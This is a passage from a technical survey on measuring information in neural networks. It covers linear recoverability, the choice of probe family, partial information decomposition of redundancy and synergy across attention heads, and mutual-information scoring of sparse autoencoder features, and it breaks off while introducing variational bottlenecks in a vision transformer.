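The same approach can replace information about the input, I(X;T), with a measure of how well a decoder reconstructs it. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for convolutional networks, whose layers apply the same filters to every small patch of their input. They take one patch from each of 40,000 images, pass it through the layer and train a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. On patches from another 8,000 images,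 they then measure

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the patches)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the decoder does no better than predicting the average patch. Xu and colleagues showed that V-information reduces to R² times the total variance if V contains linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size. Recoverability with a linear decoder is therefore closely related to V-information.

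The measure is finite for deterministic networks and takes little enough compute to use on large ones. In seven of nine image classifiers, recoverability was close to 1 in the first layer but only 0.1 to 0.4 in the last, counting only layers with filters wider than one pixel. The best predictor of recoverability was the number of directions in which the input patches vary, relative to the number of outputs, rather than depth. Training did not consistently preserve more of the input, since in 10 of 13 trained models, including four trained on smaller images, the trained layers were on average less recoverable than layers with random weights.

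However, each decoder reconstructs the layer's own input, not the original image X. A late layer with R² near 1 may preserve nearly everything it receives, even if earlier layers have discarded most of the image. Information planes compare every layer with X, so these R² values can't simply replace I(X;T) on the horizontal axis.

Recoverability can also rank layers differently from mutual information because it gives more weight to directions with high variance. Suppose a patch has one independent Gaussian direction with variance 100 and ten with variance 1, and a layer adds noise of variance 1 to each of its outputs. A layer that passes on only the high-variance direction carries 3.3 bits about the patch, and the best reconstruction from its outputs has an R² of 0.90. A layer that passes on only the ten low-variance directions carries 5 bits, but the best reconstruction has an R² of just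 0.05.

Spiridonov and colleagues saw similar reversals when they modelled the patches of four layers as Gaussian and added noise to make the exact information finite. In 6 of 16 comparisons between trained and random filters, exact information and recoverability gave different results for which filters preserved more. Recoverability followed the exact information more closely on tiny binary patches, with a rank correlation of 0.85 for a linear decoder and 0.97 for the best possible decoder.

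Larger decoders also kept recovering more from layers with real bottlenecks, so the linear values understate what the output preserves. But the linear decoder and the largest one gave the same sign for the difference between trained and random layers in 18 of 20 cases. Comparisons may therefore be more reliable than the values.

### Simple or powerful probes

All these measures depend on the family of predictors, and usually also on the training method and dataset. Two researchers can measure the same layer correctly and report different values because they chose different families. The choice of family can also change how two layers rank. With linear logistic probes, a layer that outputs T from the four-value example scores 0 bits and one that outputs T² scores 1 bit, but both score 1 bit with quadratic probes.

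One argument for simple probes is that they show how a representation is organised. If a linear probe can recover a property, a later part of the network could obtain it with a weighted sum, which is the first step in an ordinary layer's calculation. Simple probes also have less capacity to memorise, and their V-information takes fewer samples to estimate. Success with a simple probe is therefore more informative about the representation than the same success with a large probe network, which might have performed most of the computation needed to extract the property.

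The network being studied, however, can also use nonlinear operations. In the four-value example, two ReLU neurons can compute max(0, T) and max(0, −T), and their sum is the absolute value of T, which separates the labels. A linear probe that extracted nothing from T could therefore extract the full bit after one more layer. Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information. A weak probe can easily make a layer seem to lack a property.

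Hewitt and colleagues suggest treating the probe family V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property. For example, if parts of speech correspond to directions in activation space, linear probes should be able to recover them. On this view, researchers need a reason from outside the probing experiment to choose V, and shouldn't just pick whichever probe gives the most striking result. Voita and Titov showed that description length is less sensitive to the probe's settings, but Hewitt and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose which probes the code may use.

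The right probe depends on what a researcher wants to claim. If the claim is that a property is easy to read, a simple probe with a suitable control is better evidence than a powerful one. A researcher who argues that a layer has lost the property should try the strongest probes available, though their failure does not prove that the information is gone. Success with either kind of probe does not show that the network uses the information.

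## Information shared among several parts of a network

Adding up the information that each neuron carries about a property can overestimate the information in the whole layer, because several neurons may carry the same information, or underestimate it, because some information exists only in combinations of neurons. The same is true of attention heads, the components of a language model that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one.

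### Copies and exclusive-or

Suppose two neurons both fire exactly when an input has a property Y, and half of all inputs have it. Each neuron's activation carries 1 bit about Y, and together they still carry 1 bit, so adding the two values counts the same bit twice. For a layer of 100 such neurons, the sum would be 100 bits, even though the entropy of Y is 1 bit.

Let the outputs of two neurons, T₁ and T₂, be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Knowing T₁ does not help predict Y, because T₂ is still equally likely to match or differ from T₁, and the same is true of knowing only T₂. Each neuron alone therefore carries 0 bits about Y, but the two together determine Y and carry 1 bit. A researcher who discarded every neuron that had zero mutual information with Y would discard both.

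Information that several sources each carry is redundant, and information that only their combination carries is synergistic. A source here can be a neuron, a head or any other part of the network. The chain rule gives the right total in both cases:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) = I(T₁;Y) + I(T₂;Y|T₁)

But it doesn't divide the total fairly between the neurons. When they are copies of each other, it assigns the whole bit to whichever neuron comes first in the formula.

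### Interaction information

Interaction information is the joint information minus the separate values:

I(T₁,T₂;Y) − I(T₁;Y) − I(T₂;Y)

Interaction information is −1 bit for the copies and +1 bit for exclusive-or. Because its true value can be negative, a negative estimate is not necessarily wrong, whereas a negative estimate of mutual information always is. Some papers reverse the sign and call the result co-information.

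Redundancy and synergy can also cancel. Suppose a, b and c are independent fair bits. In one network, T₁ holds a, T₂ holds b, and Y consists of both. In another, T₁ holds c and a, T₂ holds c and b, and Y consists of c and the exclusive-or of a and b. The values in bits are:

| Case | I(T₁;Y) | I(T₂;Y) | I(T₁,T₂;Y) | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
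| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy plus exclusive-or | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last two rows are identical, even though they describe different cases. In one, the neurons carry separate bits. In the other, they share one bit, and a second bit can be read only from the neurons together.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting the joint information into four amounts, none of them negative. They are the redundant information (Red), the information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and the synergistic information (Syn):

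I(T₁,T₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

I(T₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

I(T₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

Subtracting the last two equations from the first shows that interaction information equals Syn − Red. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that a system can have both synergy and redundancy at once, which the difference does not show.

We can measure the three quantities on the left, but the right side has four unknowns. For the separate bits, Red = 0 solves the equations with 1 bit unique to each source and no synergy. Red = 1 also solves them, with nothing unique and 1 bit of synergy, and so does any value in between. We have to define one of the four terms before we can calculate the others.

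### Two definitions that disagree

The simplest definition is minimum mutual information, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two separate values:

Red = min{ I(T₁;Y), I(T₂;Y) }

Barrett (2014) introduced it in *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing*, and it is the standard choice for Gaussian variables. It always leaves at least one source with no unique information.

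Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains their idea using Alice, who sees only T₁. If T₁ has unique information about Y, Alice must be able to prove it to someone who sees only T₂, for instance by winning bets about Y that the other person would lose. Her success depends on how T₁ and T₂ each relate to Y, but not on how they relate to each other. Unique information should therefore be the same for every joint distribution Q that preserves the relationships of T₁ and T₂ to Y.

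The quantity I(T₁;Y|T₂) equals Un₁ + Syn, and it does vary among these distributions. Bertschinger and colleagues take its lowest value, to remove as much synergy as possible:

Un₁ = min over Q of I_Q(T₁;Y|T₂)

For the separate bits, Y reveals both T₁ and T₂, so the true distribution is the only one that qualifies. Under it, T₁ adds 1 bit to what T₂ reveals about Y. The two definitions then give these results, in bits:

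| Definition | Redundant | Unique to T₁ | Unique to T₂ | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum mutual information | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Most people would probably prefer the second row, since the neurons hold unrelated bits. Minimum mutual information treats equal amounts of information as the same information. It can't distinguish the separate bits from the copy plus exclusive-or, because it uses only the three measured values, which are equal in the two cases. Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, compares the sources separately for each value of Y and averages the smaller amounts, but it also finds 1 bit of redundancy here.

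The two definitions agree on many other cases, but a third can still differ from both. If Y is 1 only when two independent fair bits are both 1, each bit carries 0.31 bits about Y and the two together carry 0.81. Both definitions give 0.5 bits of synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) applies a third definition to the same case, counting only what someone could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either bit alone. The best such disclosure is whether the two bits match, which gives 0.31 bits of synergy.

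Even where definitions agree, synergy may not mean that features combine different facts about the input. For example, two copies of the feature that detects a property correctly 90% of the time each carry 0.53 bits about that property. If their errors are independent, together they carry 0.74 bits, because agreement between them makes an error less likely. Both definitions give 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.21 bits of synergy, although the features are two noisy readings of the same fact.

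### Axioms that cannot all hold

One way to choose a definition of redundancy is to list the properties it should have. Williams and Beer required that the order of the sources make no difference, that the redundancy of a single source be its mutual information with Y, and that adding a source never increase redundancy. Many definitions satisfy these rules. Another proposed rule, the identity axiom, requires the redundancy to equal I(T₁;T₂) when Y is the pair (T₁,T₂). This rules out minimum mutual information, which gives a positive redundancy when T₁ and T₂ are independent bits, even though I(T₁;T₂) is zero.

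Rauh and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering unique information*, proved that no decomposition for any number of sources can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every term non-negative. Three sources are enough for a counterexample. Let T₁ and T₂ be independent fair bits, let T₃ be their exclusive-or, and let Y consist of all three:

1. Any two of the bits determine the third, so the three sources carry 2 bits about Y in total.
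2. Any two of the bits are independent, so the identity axiom makes the redundancy between them zero.
3. T₂ and T₃ together determine T₁. The 1 bit in T₁ is therefore redundant between T₁ on one side and the pair on the other.
4. The same holds for T₂ and for T₃. These are three separate terms of the decomposition, and they add up to 3 bits.

Since the total is only 2 bits, some other term must be negative. A definition that gives the intuitive result for two separate bits can therefore produce negative terms once a third source is added.

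*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) reports further conflicts, finding that core properties of classical information theory cannot in general all hold in a decomposition. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) maps which of the desired properties are compatible, which can help researchers choose a definition for a particular purpose. No definition has all the desired properties.

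### Why studies fall back on pairs

With three sources, some information may be available both from T₁ alone and from T₂ and T₃ together, but not from T₂ or T₃ alone. This information needs its own term. In general, there is one term for every collection of groups of sources in which no group contains another. That makes 4 terms for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six.

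Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more sources. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. A computer can work through the pairs one by one. More sources also require more data, and errors in the estimated information carry over into every term.

An analysis of pairs can miss synergy completely. Suppose Y records whether an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1. Any two of the bits together give no information about Y, while all three give 1 bit. Researchers can also use a summary such as O-information, which covers many variables at once, but it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel as they do in interaction information.

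*A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) went beyond pairs and measured interaction information among triples of heads in the same layer. The study covered BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 maths problems. It reduced each head's output to the positions of the tokens that received the most attention. The interaction information was negative for every triple, which Bouchaffra interprets as redundancy among the heads.

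These results may have a simpler explanation. In BERT's first layer, nearly every pair of heads had a mutual information of 6.215 nats. This is the natural logarithm of 500, the value we would get if each head produced a different code for each of the 500 problems. Any head's code would then identify the problem and so determine every other head's code, whatever the heads were doing. The same effect gave every layer of the 12-digit network 12 bits about its input. The GPT-2 results also fit this explanation, since a triple containing a head with fewer distinct codes had a value of −5.403, close in magnitude to the smallest pair values.

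### The synergistic core

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied the decomposition to pairs of components in models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 families. The components were attention heads in every model except DeepSeek's, where they were experts, which are subnetworks that the model uses only a few of for each token.

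The models generated 100 tokens in response to each of 60 short prompts, which ranged from grammar corrections to invented sports. For every token, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues recorded the length (the L2 norm) of each head's or expert's output vector. They then examined how the lengths for a pair of components at one token predict the pair's lengths at the next. Each of the four kinds of information at the first token can turn into any of the four at the next, so there are 16 terms. They measured synergy as the information that is synergistic at both tokens, and redundancy as the information redundant at both.

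They averaged these values over all pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. Heads in the middle layers were the most synergistic, and heads in the early and late layers were the most redundant. In copies of Pythia-1B saved throughout training, the pattern was absent at first and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare the pattern to the human brain, where a similar analysis found more synergy in regions linked to complex thought than in sensory and motor regions.

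The difference between two ranks is a relative measure. The differences always sum to zero across all heads, so some heads would count as synergistic even in a network where redundancy exceeded synergy for every pair. The study found how the relatively synergistic heads are arranged by layer, but it did not show that synergy exceeds redundancy in the middle layers.

To test whether the synergistic heads matter, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ran three experiments:

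- **Switching components off.** They removed heads or experts in order of synergy, and compared the effect on the model's next-token probabilities with five random orders. Removal in order of synergy changed the probabilities more in all four models they tested.
- **Adding noise.** They disturbed the most synergistic 25% of the heads and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy fell more than it did when they disturbed random heads, and disturbing redundant heads had the smallest effect.
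- **Further training.** They updated only half of the heads in a small maths model, with five runs for each choice of heads. In reinforcement learning, updating the more synergistic half gave better results than updating a random half (by about 1.4 standard deviations) or the more redundant half (by about 5). In supervised training, the choice made no significant difference.

The standard deviations in the last experiment measure the spread between runs. A difference of 5 standard deviations means that the advantage was very consistent, not that accuracy rose much.

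These interventions are better evidence than the layer pattern alone, but they don't isolate the effect of synergy. Most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers, while the random heads came from the whole model. The middle layers may simply matter more for mathematics. Comparing the synergistic heads with less synergistic ones from the same layers would help settle this, but Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues don't describe such a comparison.

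### What the length of a vector leaves out

The length of a head's output shows how strong the output is but not its direction. Suppose a head outputs a vector v for French text and −v for English text, and the two languages are equally common. The vector carries 1 bit about the language, but its length carries none. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification and can't capture everything a head encodes.

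By the data processing inequality, the lengths can't carry more information than the vectors, but synergy between summaries can be higher or lower than synergy between the full outputs. To see how it can be higher, suppose one head outputs two bits, a and the exclusive-or of a and b, another head outputs b, and Y is that exclusive-or. The first head's output already contains Y, so there is no synergy. If a researcher records only a from the first head, the pair becomes the exclusive-or example, with 1 bit of synergy.

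There is also some doubt about which definition the study used. Its methods section gives I_min as the measure of redundancy, but Riedl and Rosas state that it used minimum mutual information, and Rosas is also an author of the study. Both definitions give 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the separate bits, whereas Bertschinger's definition gives zero for both. It would be useful to know whether the layer pattern holds under other definitions.

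### Reasoning steps and images

Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, study the text that a model writes while reasoning, not its activations. Their two sources are the current step and all earlier steps, and the target is the final answer. For each problem, another language model writes up to 50 variants with different numbers but the same steps. A separate sentence encoder turns each piece of text into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 10 groups. They compute the decomposition from the group labels alone, using Bertschinger's definition.

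A step counts as repetitive when its redundant information exceeds both its unique and its synergistic information. On PRMBench, a benchmark with labels for redundant steps, this rule was 61.91% accurate, compared with about 52% for text similarity and about 48% for a measure of information gain.

Halder and colleagues also found that reasoning with more repetitive steps tended to be longer, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 on grade-school maths problems. Part of this correlation probably arises because they count repetitive steps, and a longer text has more steps to count. They also averaged over groups of texts with similar lengths, which tends to raise correlations.

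The estimates depend on the number of clusters. In one example, going from 10 to 20 clusters raised the synergy of a step from 0.12 to 0.34 and its redundancy from 0.36 to 0.50, although the step's unique information remained the largest term. With 20 clusters for each of the three variables, there are 8,000 combinations, and the example had only 1,000 samples. The usual setup has 10 clusters per variable, and so 1,000 combinations, but only 50 variants, which is one sample for every 20 combinations.

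The decomposition fits more naturally when there really are two sources. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, examined 26 models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One source is the average of the image's embedding vectors, the other is the average of the text's, and the target is the model's own answer. On two of the four datasets, a large share of the information was synergistic. On the other two, which include a set of medical questions, synergy was lower and information unique to the text was higher.

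Information unique to the image was small throughout, which may have more to do with the task than with the models. Xiu and colleagues replaced the text with noise to see what a model would answer from the image alone, but a model can seldom work out the answer from an image without the question.

### Synergy as a test of emergence

Riedl and Rosas think that AI researchers need this framework despite its problems. People describe attention heads, groups of AI agents and teams of humans and AI as "more than the sum of their parts", but they mean different things by it and can't compare their claims. Riedl and Rosas propose calling behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. Simpler measures mix synergy with redundancy, so in their view researchers need to distinguish the two even when they can't calculate every term.

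The criterion they call precise and falsifiable can give different results under different definitions. The two neurons with separate bits meet it under minimum mutual information but fail it under Bertschinger's definition, even though the probabilities are the same. The two noisy copies meet it under both, and few people would call them emergent.

Riedl and Rosas accept that some of the desired properties are incompatible and that no definition is best for every purpose. They reply that many definitions agree in practice, and that researchers should choose one on theoretical grounds and repeat the analysis with another that could give a different result. They also want researchers to state what they chose as the parts, the target and the timescale, because the theory doesn't determine these either. They warn that synergy in a system's behaviour does not show that its mechanism works by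 combining parts. These rules are sensible, but they make the result of the test depend partly on the researchers' choices.

Some claims don't depend on that choice. Redundancy can't exceed the smaller of the two separate values, and no term can be negative. If we write J for the interaction information, every definition that respects these limits must give

max(0, J) ≤ Syn ≤ J + min{ I(T₁;Y), I(T₂;Y) }

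A positive interaction information therefore guarantees synergy, and the limits on synergy nearly coincide if one of the sources carries almost no information alone. Riedl and Rosas reason similarly about teams of humans and AI, by looking at questions that the AI could not answer alone. The lower and upper limits are both 1 bit for exclusive-or, 0 and 0.21 bits for the noisy copies, and 0 and 1 bit for the separate bits. In the last two cases, we cannot tell whether there is any synergy without first choosing a definition of it, however much data we have.

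## Measuring single features and inserted bottlenecks

Most of the difficulties described so far come from variables with too many dimensions or from networks without noise. Researchers can avoid both by choosing what to measure. They can compare one feature with one labelled property, so that each variable has only a few values. They can also insert into the network a bottleneck, which is a noisy channel whose form they know, and measure how much information passes through it.

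### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron is often a poor choice of feature because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations T as a much longer list of features F, nearly all of which are zero for any given input:

F = φ(W₁T + b₁)

T̂ = W₂F + b₂

Here φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and T̂ is a reconstruction of the activations. Training minimises

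‖T − T̂‖² + λ Σ |Fᵢ|

so it rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained one of these on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It turns 4,096 activations into 65,536 features and keeps 256 of them for each token.

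Many SAE features correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word or a grammatical structure. The SAE calculates each feature from a layer's activations alone, so by the data processing inequality, the layer carries at least as much information about any property as the feature does.

### The closed form for a feature and a label

Suppose a property is present in a fraction π of the inputs. A feature fires on a fraction a of the inputs that have the property and a fraction b of those that lack it. Overall it fires on a fraction m = πa + (1 − π)b, and its mutual information with the property is

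I = H(m) − πH(a) − (1 − π)H(b)

where H(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For the feature from the opening example, which fires on 90% of positives and 10% of negatives, this gives 0.53 bits when π is one half.

The calculation needs only three frequencies, which a researcher can count. With 1,000 labelled inputs, the standard error for this feature is about 0.03 bits. The researcher doesn't have to train anything, and the number of neurons in the layer doesn't matter.

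SAE features vary in strength, so deciding whether one "fires" requires a threshold. As *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes, reducing features to on and off discards their magnitude. The closed form therefore gives a lower bound on the information a feature carries about the label. Sorting the activation into several bins keeps more of that information, and with one activation and a yes-or-no label, there are still few cells to count.

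Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, used binned estimates of this kind to detect hallucinations. They studied language models that answer from documents supplied with the question. The label was whether an answer contradicted those documents or went beyond them. For each SAE feature, they took its highest activation in the answer, estimated its mutual information with the label, and kept the top-ranked features. They then trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

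Performance here is the probability that the detector gives a hallucinated answer a higher score than a faithful one. Across two Llama 2 models and two datasets, it was between 0.84 and 0.90, while the best competing method in each case reached between 0.75 and 0.85. As the number of features dropped from 1,024 to one, performance fell more slowly when the features were chosen by mutual information than when they were chosen at random. So the ranking finds useful features, at least for detecting hallucinations.

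The magnitude of the values also mattered. With Llama 3.2 1B, the detector was more accurate using values taken before the SAE's nonlinear function than after it (78.1% versus 76.1% on one dataset, and 68.7% versus 56.4% on another). That function sets most values to zero, which may discard some of the evidence.

### What one number hides

When half of the inputs have the property, a feature that fires on about 73% of positives and no negatives also carries 0.53 bits. We can call it the 73/0 feature, and the one from the opening example the 90/10 feature. The 73/0 feature gives no false alarms but misses about 27% of positives, while the 90/10 feature misses only 10% but also fires on 10% of negatives. Someone who wants to block dangerous requests would choose the 90/10 feature, and someone who wants to accuse a student of cheating would choose the 73/0 feature. Mutual information can't guide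 this choice because it is about the same for both features.

Mutual information also does not show whether a feature signals the presence of a property or its absence. Two of the most predictive features that Xiong and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B have opposite meanings, according to descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from examples. One fires on numbers and dates that the documents do not support, such as an age they never mention, and the other fires on words that they do support. Mutual information can rank both highly, but only the fitted curves show that one raises the estimated risk of hallucination while the other lowers it.

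A single value can also miss a property that the SAE has divided among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose ten features each fire on a different tenth of the positives and never on negatives. Each carries only 0.05 bits, but together they carry the full bit, because an input has the property exactly when one of the ten fires. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* therefore matches a concept to a group of features, joined by a logical "or". Taking the features with the highest individual scores tends to select several that detect the same cases.

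### Base rates and normalisation

The value also depends on how common the property is. If the property becomes rare while the feature fires on the same fractions of positives and negatives, the information falls, though nothing in the network has changed:

| Feature | Property in 50% of inputs | Property in 1% of inputs | Share of the label's entropy at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.53 bits | 0.025 bits | 31% |
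| 73/0 | 0.53 bits | 0.054 bits | 67% |
| 60/0 | 0.40 bits | 0.043 bits | 53% |

When 1% of inputs have the property, the 90/10 feature fires on 10.8% of inputs, and only one firing in twelve is correct. The 60/0 feature, which fires on 60% of positives and no negatives, carries less information than the 90/10 feature when the property is common and more when it is rare. Two researchers using the same model and the same SAE could therefore pick different "best" features because one collected more positive examples.

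Xiong and colleagues derive an approximation for features that fire rarely, in which the information is proportional to π(1 − π). This factor is 25 times smaller at 1% than at 50%. (The approximation is accurate only if the feature fires at similar rates with and without the property.)

Part of the fall occurs because a rare property has little entropy. A property in 1% of inputs has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so no feature could carry more information about it than that. A common remedy is to divide the mutual information by the label's entropy. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) does this in its search for the neurons in a multilingual BERT model that encode properties such as number, gender and tense. The study compared 29 combinations of language and property. Their raw figures would not be comparable, because a property with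 six equally common values has an entropy of 2.6 bits and one with two values has at most 1. The researchers consider the resulting percentage easier to interpret, and warn that accuracy can mislead when classes are unbalanced. For a property in 1% of inputs, always answering "absent" is 99% accurate but requires no information about the input.

Dividing by the label's entropy doesn't remove the dependence on base rates. At the lower base rate, the 90/10 feature falls from 53% to 31%, while the 73/0 feature rises from 53% to 67%. Dividing by the feature's own entropy instead gives 5% and 86% at that base rate. Any report of a normalised value should therefore include both the denominator and the base rate.

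Other scores have the same problem. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts from activations, selects SAE features by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Unlike mutual information, it can be negative, so it distinguishes features that indicate a concept from those that indicate its absence. But when the share of inputs with the property falls from 50% to 1%, the coefficient falls from 0.80 to 0.26 for the 90/10 feature and rises from 0.76 to 0.85 for the 73/0 feature.

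Morise fixes the base rate by treating two datasets as equally likely sources of a text, whatever their actual sizes. The label is the dataset the text came from. The mutual information then equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the feature's firing patterns on the two datasets, and it depends only on the two firing rates. This seems the best option for comparing features across datasets, provided that the researcher also reports the rates. Morise adds the values over all features to measure how far apart two datasets are, and uses this measure to steer a model towards one of them. Because features can be redundant, as the earlier examples showed, this sum is not the information that the features carry together.

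Even with equal base rates, the mutual information between a feature and a label depends on which inputs make up each class. Suppose a feature fires on French and Spanish text alike, and half of the texts are French. The feature carries 1 bit about whether a text is French if the other half are English, and none if they are Spanish.

The hallucination detector's performance depended heavily on its training dataset. When trained on AggreFact with Llama 2 7B, it scored 0.83 on AggreFact but only 0.53 on RAGTruth, close to the chance score of 0.5. The features may have been less informative on RAGTruth, or the curves fitted to AggreFact may not have applied there. Training on RAGTruth, which covers several kinds of task, transferred much better, with a score of 0.80 on AggreFact.

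### Testing thousands of features at once

An estimate of mutual information from counts is almost never exactly zero, even if the variables are independent. Suppose an SAE has 32,768 features, all independent of the label. A test at the usual 5% level would still flag about 1,640 of them. With 1,000 inputs, the largest estimate would be around 0.013 bits, assuming the features fire often enough for the chi-squared approximation to apply. Real effects can be nearly as small, like the 0.025 bits that the 90/10 feature carries about a rare property.

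A simple check is to shuffle the labels, recompute every value and record the largest, then repeat this many times. A real feature's value should exceed nearly all of those maxima. The scores at the top of a long ranking also tend to be overestimates, so a researcher should measure those features again on new data. Trying several thresholds makes the problem worse. *MAxBench* gives each feature its best score over nine thresholds, so each feature has nine chances to score well by luck.

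Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a more sensitive method. It starts from the 512 most active features of an SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M, with 4,096 film-review sentences labelled as positive or negative. It then works as follows:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff, an artificial variable that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional link to the label.
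2. Train one classifier on all the features and knockoffs, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Subtract the size of each knockoff's weight from the size of its feature's weight.
4. Keep the features that win by more than a margin t. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number that lose by more than t estimates how many irrelevant ones have got through.

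Enkhbayar set t so that, on average, no more than 10% of the selected features should be false discoveries, which left 129 features. The method compares regression weights, but estimates of mutual information could replace them in step 3.

The 10% guarantee assumes the activations are Gaussian when the knockoffs are generated. SAE features are zero much of the time, so the guarantee is approximate at best. Enkhbayar also concludes that about three quarters of the 512 features carry no signal relevant to sentiment. That doesn't follow, because the method tests whether a feature adds anything once the others are known. If two features were exact copies, neither would add anything to the other, even if each carried 0.53 bits on its own.

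### Continuous features and physical quantities

The closed form doesn't apply when both variables are continuous, for example when a physicist trains a network to compress simulated data into a few latent variables and wants to know which physical quantity each one tracks. The estimator GMM-MI fits the joint density of the two variables with a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities, and calculates the mutual information from the fit. The same fit gives the density of each variable alone, which avoids the mismatch that can arise when a separate model is trained for each density.

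GMM-MI was tested on toy data with known mutual information, then on networks trained on synthetic and physical data. For the networks, it estimated the mutual information between the latent variables and relevant physical quantities, and among the latent variables themselves. These estimates are useful together because a latent variable is easier to interpret if the others don't carry the same information. GMM-MI also reports the uncertainty that comes from a finite sample, which many estimators leave out. This uncertainty may not include the error that arises when a Gaussian mixture fits the density badly.

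The approach suits networks with a few latent variables, but an ordinary layer has thousands of activations. Researchers can measure what passes through such a layer by changing the network.

### An upper bound from a known channel

An inserted bottleneck receives activations T and passes on a random vector Z drawn from a distribution q(z|t) that the researcher can write down. The mutual information between T and Z is the average of ln [q(z|t) / q(z)], where q(z) is the distribution of Z over all inputs. q(z) is hard to calculate because it is a mixture with one component for every possible input.

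The variational bound replaces q(z) with a fixed reference distribution r(z), usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm splits the result into two parts:

E[D(q(z|T) ‖ r(z))] = E[ln (q(Z|T) / q(Z))] + E[ln (q(Z) / r(Z))]

= I(T;Z) + D(q(z) ‖ r(z))

The last term is a divergence, so it cannot be negative. The average divergence from the reference is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information, and the two are equal only if the outputs as a whole follow the reference distribution.

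If the bottleneck outputs Gaussian numbers with mean μ and variance σ², each number costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats

The gap can be large. A bottleneck that outputs a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 for every input passes no information, but the bound is 4.5 nats. One that outputs a mean of 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 0.1, passes one bit, or 0.69 nats. Its bound is 2.3 nats, because two narrow peaks are very different from the reference. Training tends to remove waste such as the constant mean of 3, but it may not close the gap completely.

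Unlike a near-zero lower bound from a critic or classifier, a near-zero upper bound shows that almost no information reaches the later layers, provided that none can bypass the bottleneck. The estimate is also a simple average, without the exponentials that make MINE erratic.

During training, the bound becomes a cost:

loss = task loss + β × (average divergence from the reference)

The weight β sets the penalty per nat. Suppose a message uses 0.5 nats and lowers the task loss by 0.3. Sending it lowers the total loss only if β is below 0.6. When β is very high, the bottleneck outputs the reference distribution for every input and passes no information. As β falls, messages start to pass, beginning with those that lower the task loss most per nat. The network learns how much noise to add to each message, so the researcher chooses β instead of a noise level. Making the activations larger doesn't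 avoid the penalty, because μ² grows too.

### Bottlenecks in a vision transformer

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, applied this to a small vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and keeps a running vector for each one. Only attention heads move information between patches. Murphy placed a bottleneck after each of the network's 36 heads (3 in each of 12 blocks), just before the head's output is added to a patch's running vector. The bottlenecks therefore bound all the information passed between patches without restricting each patch's information about itself.

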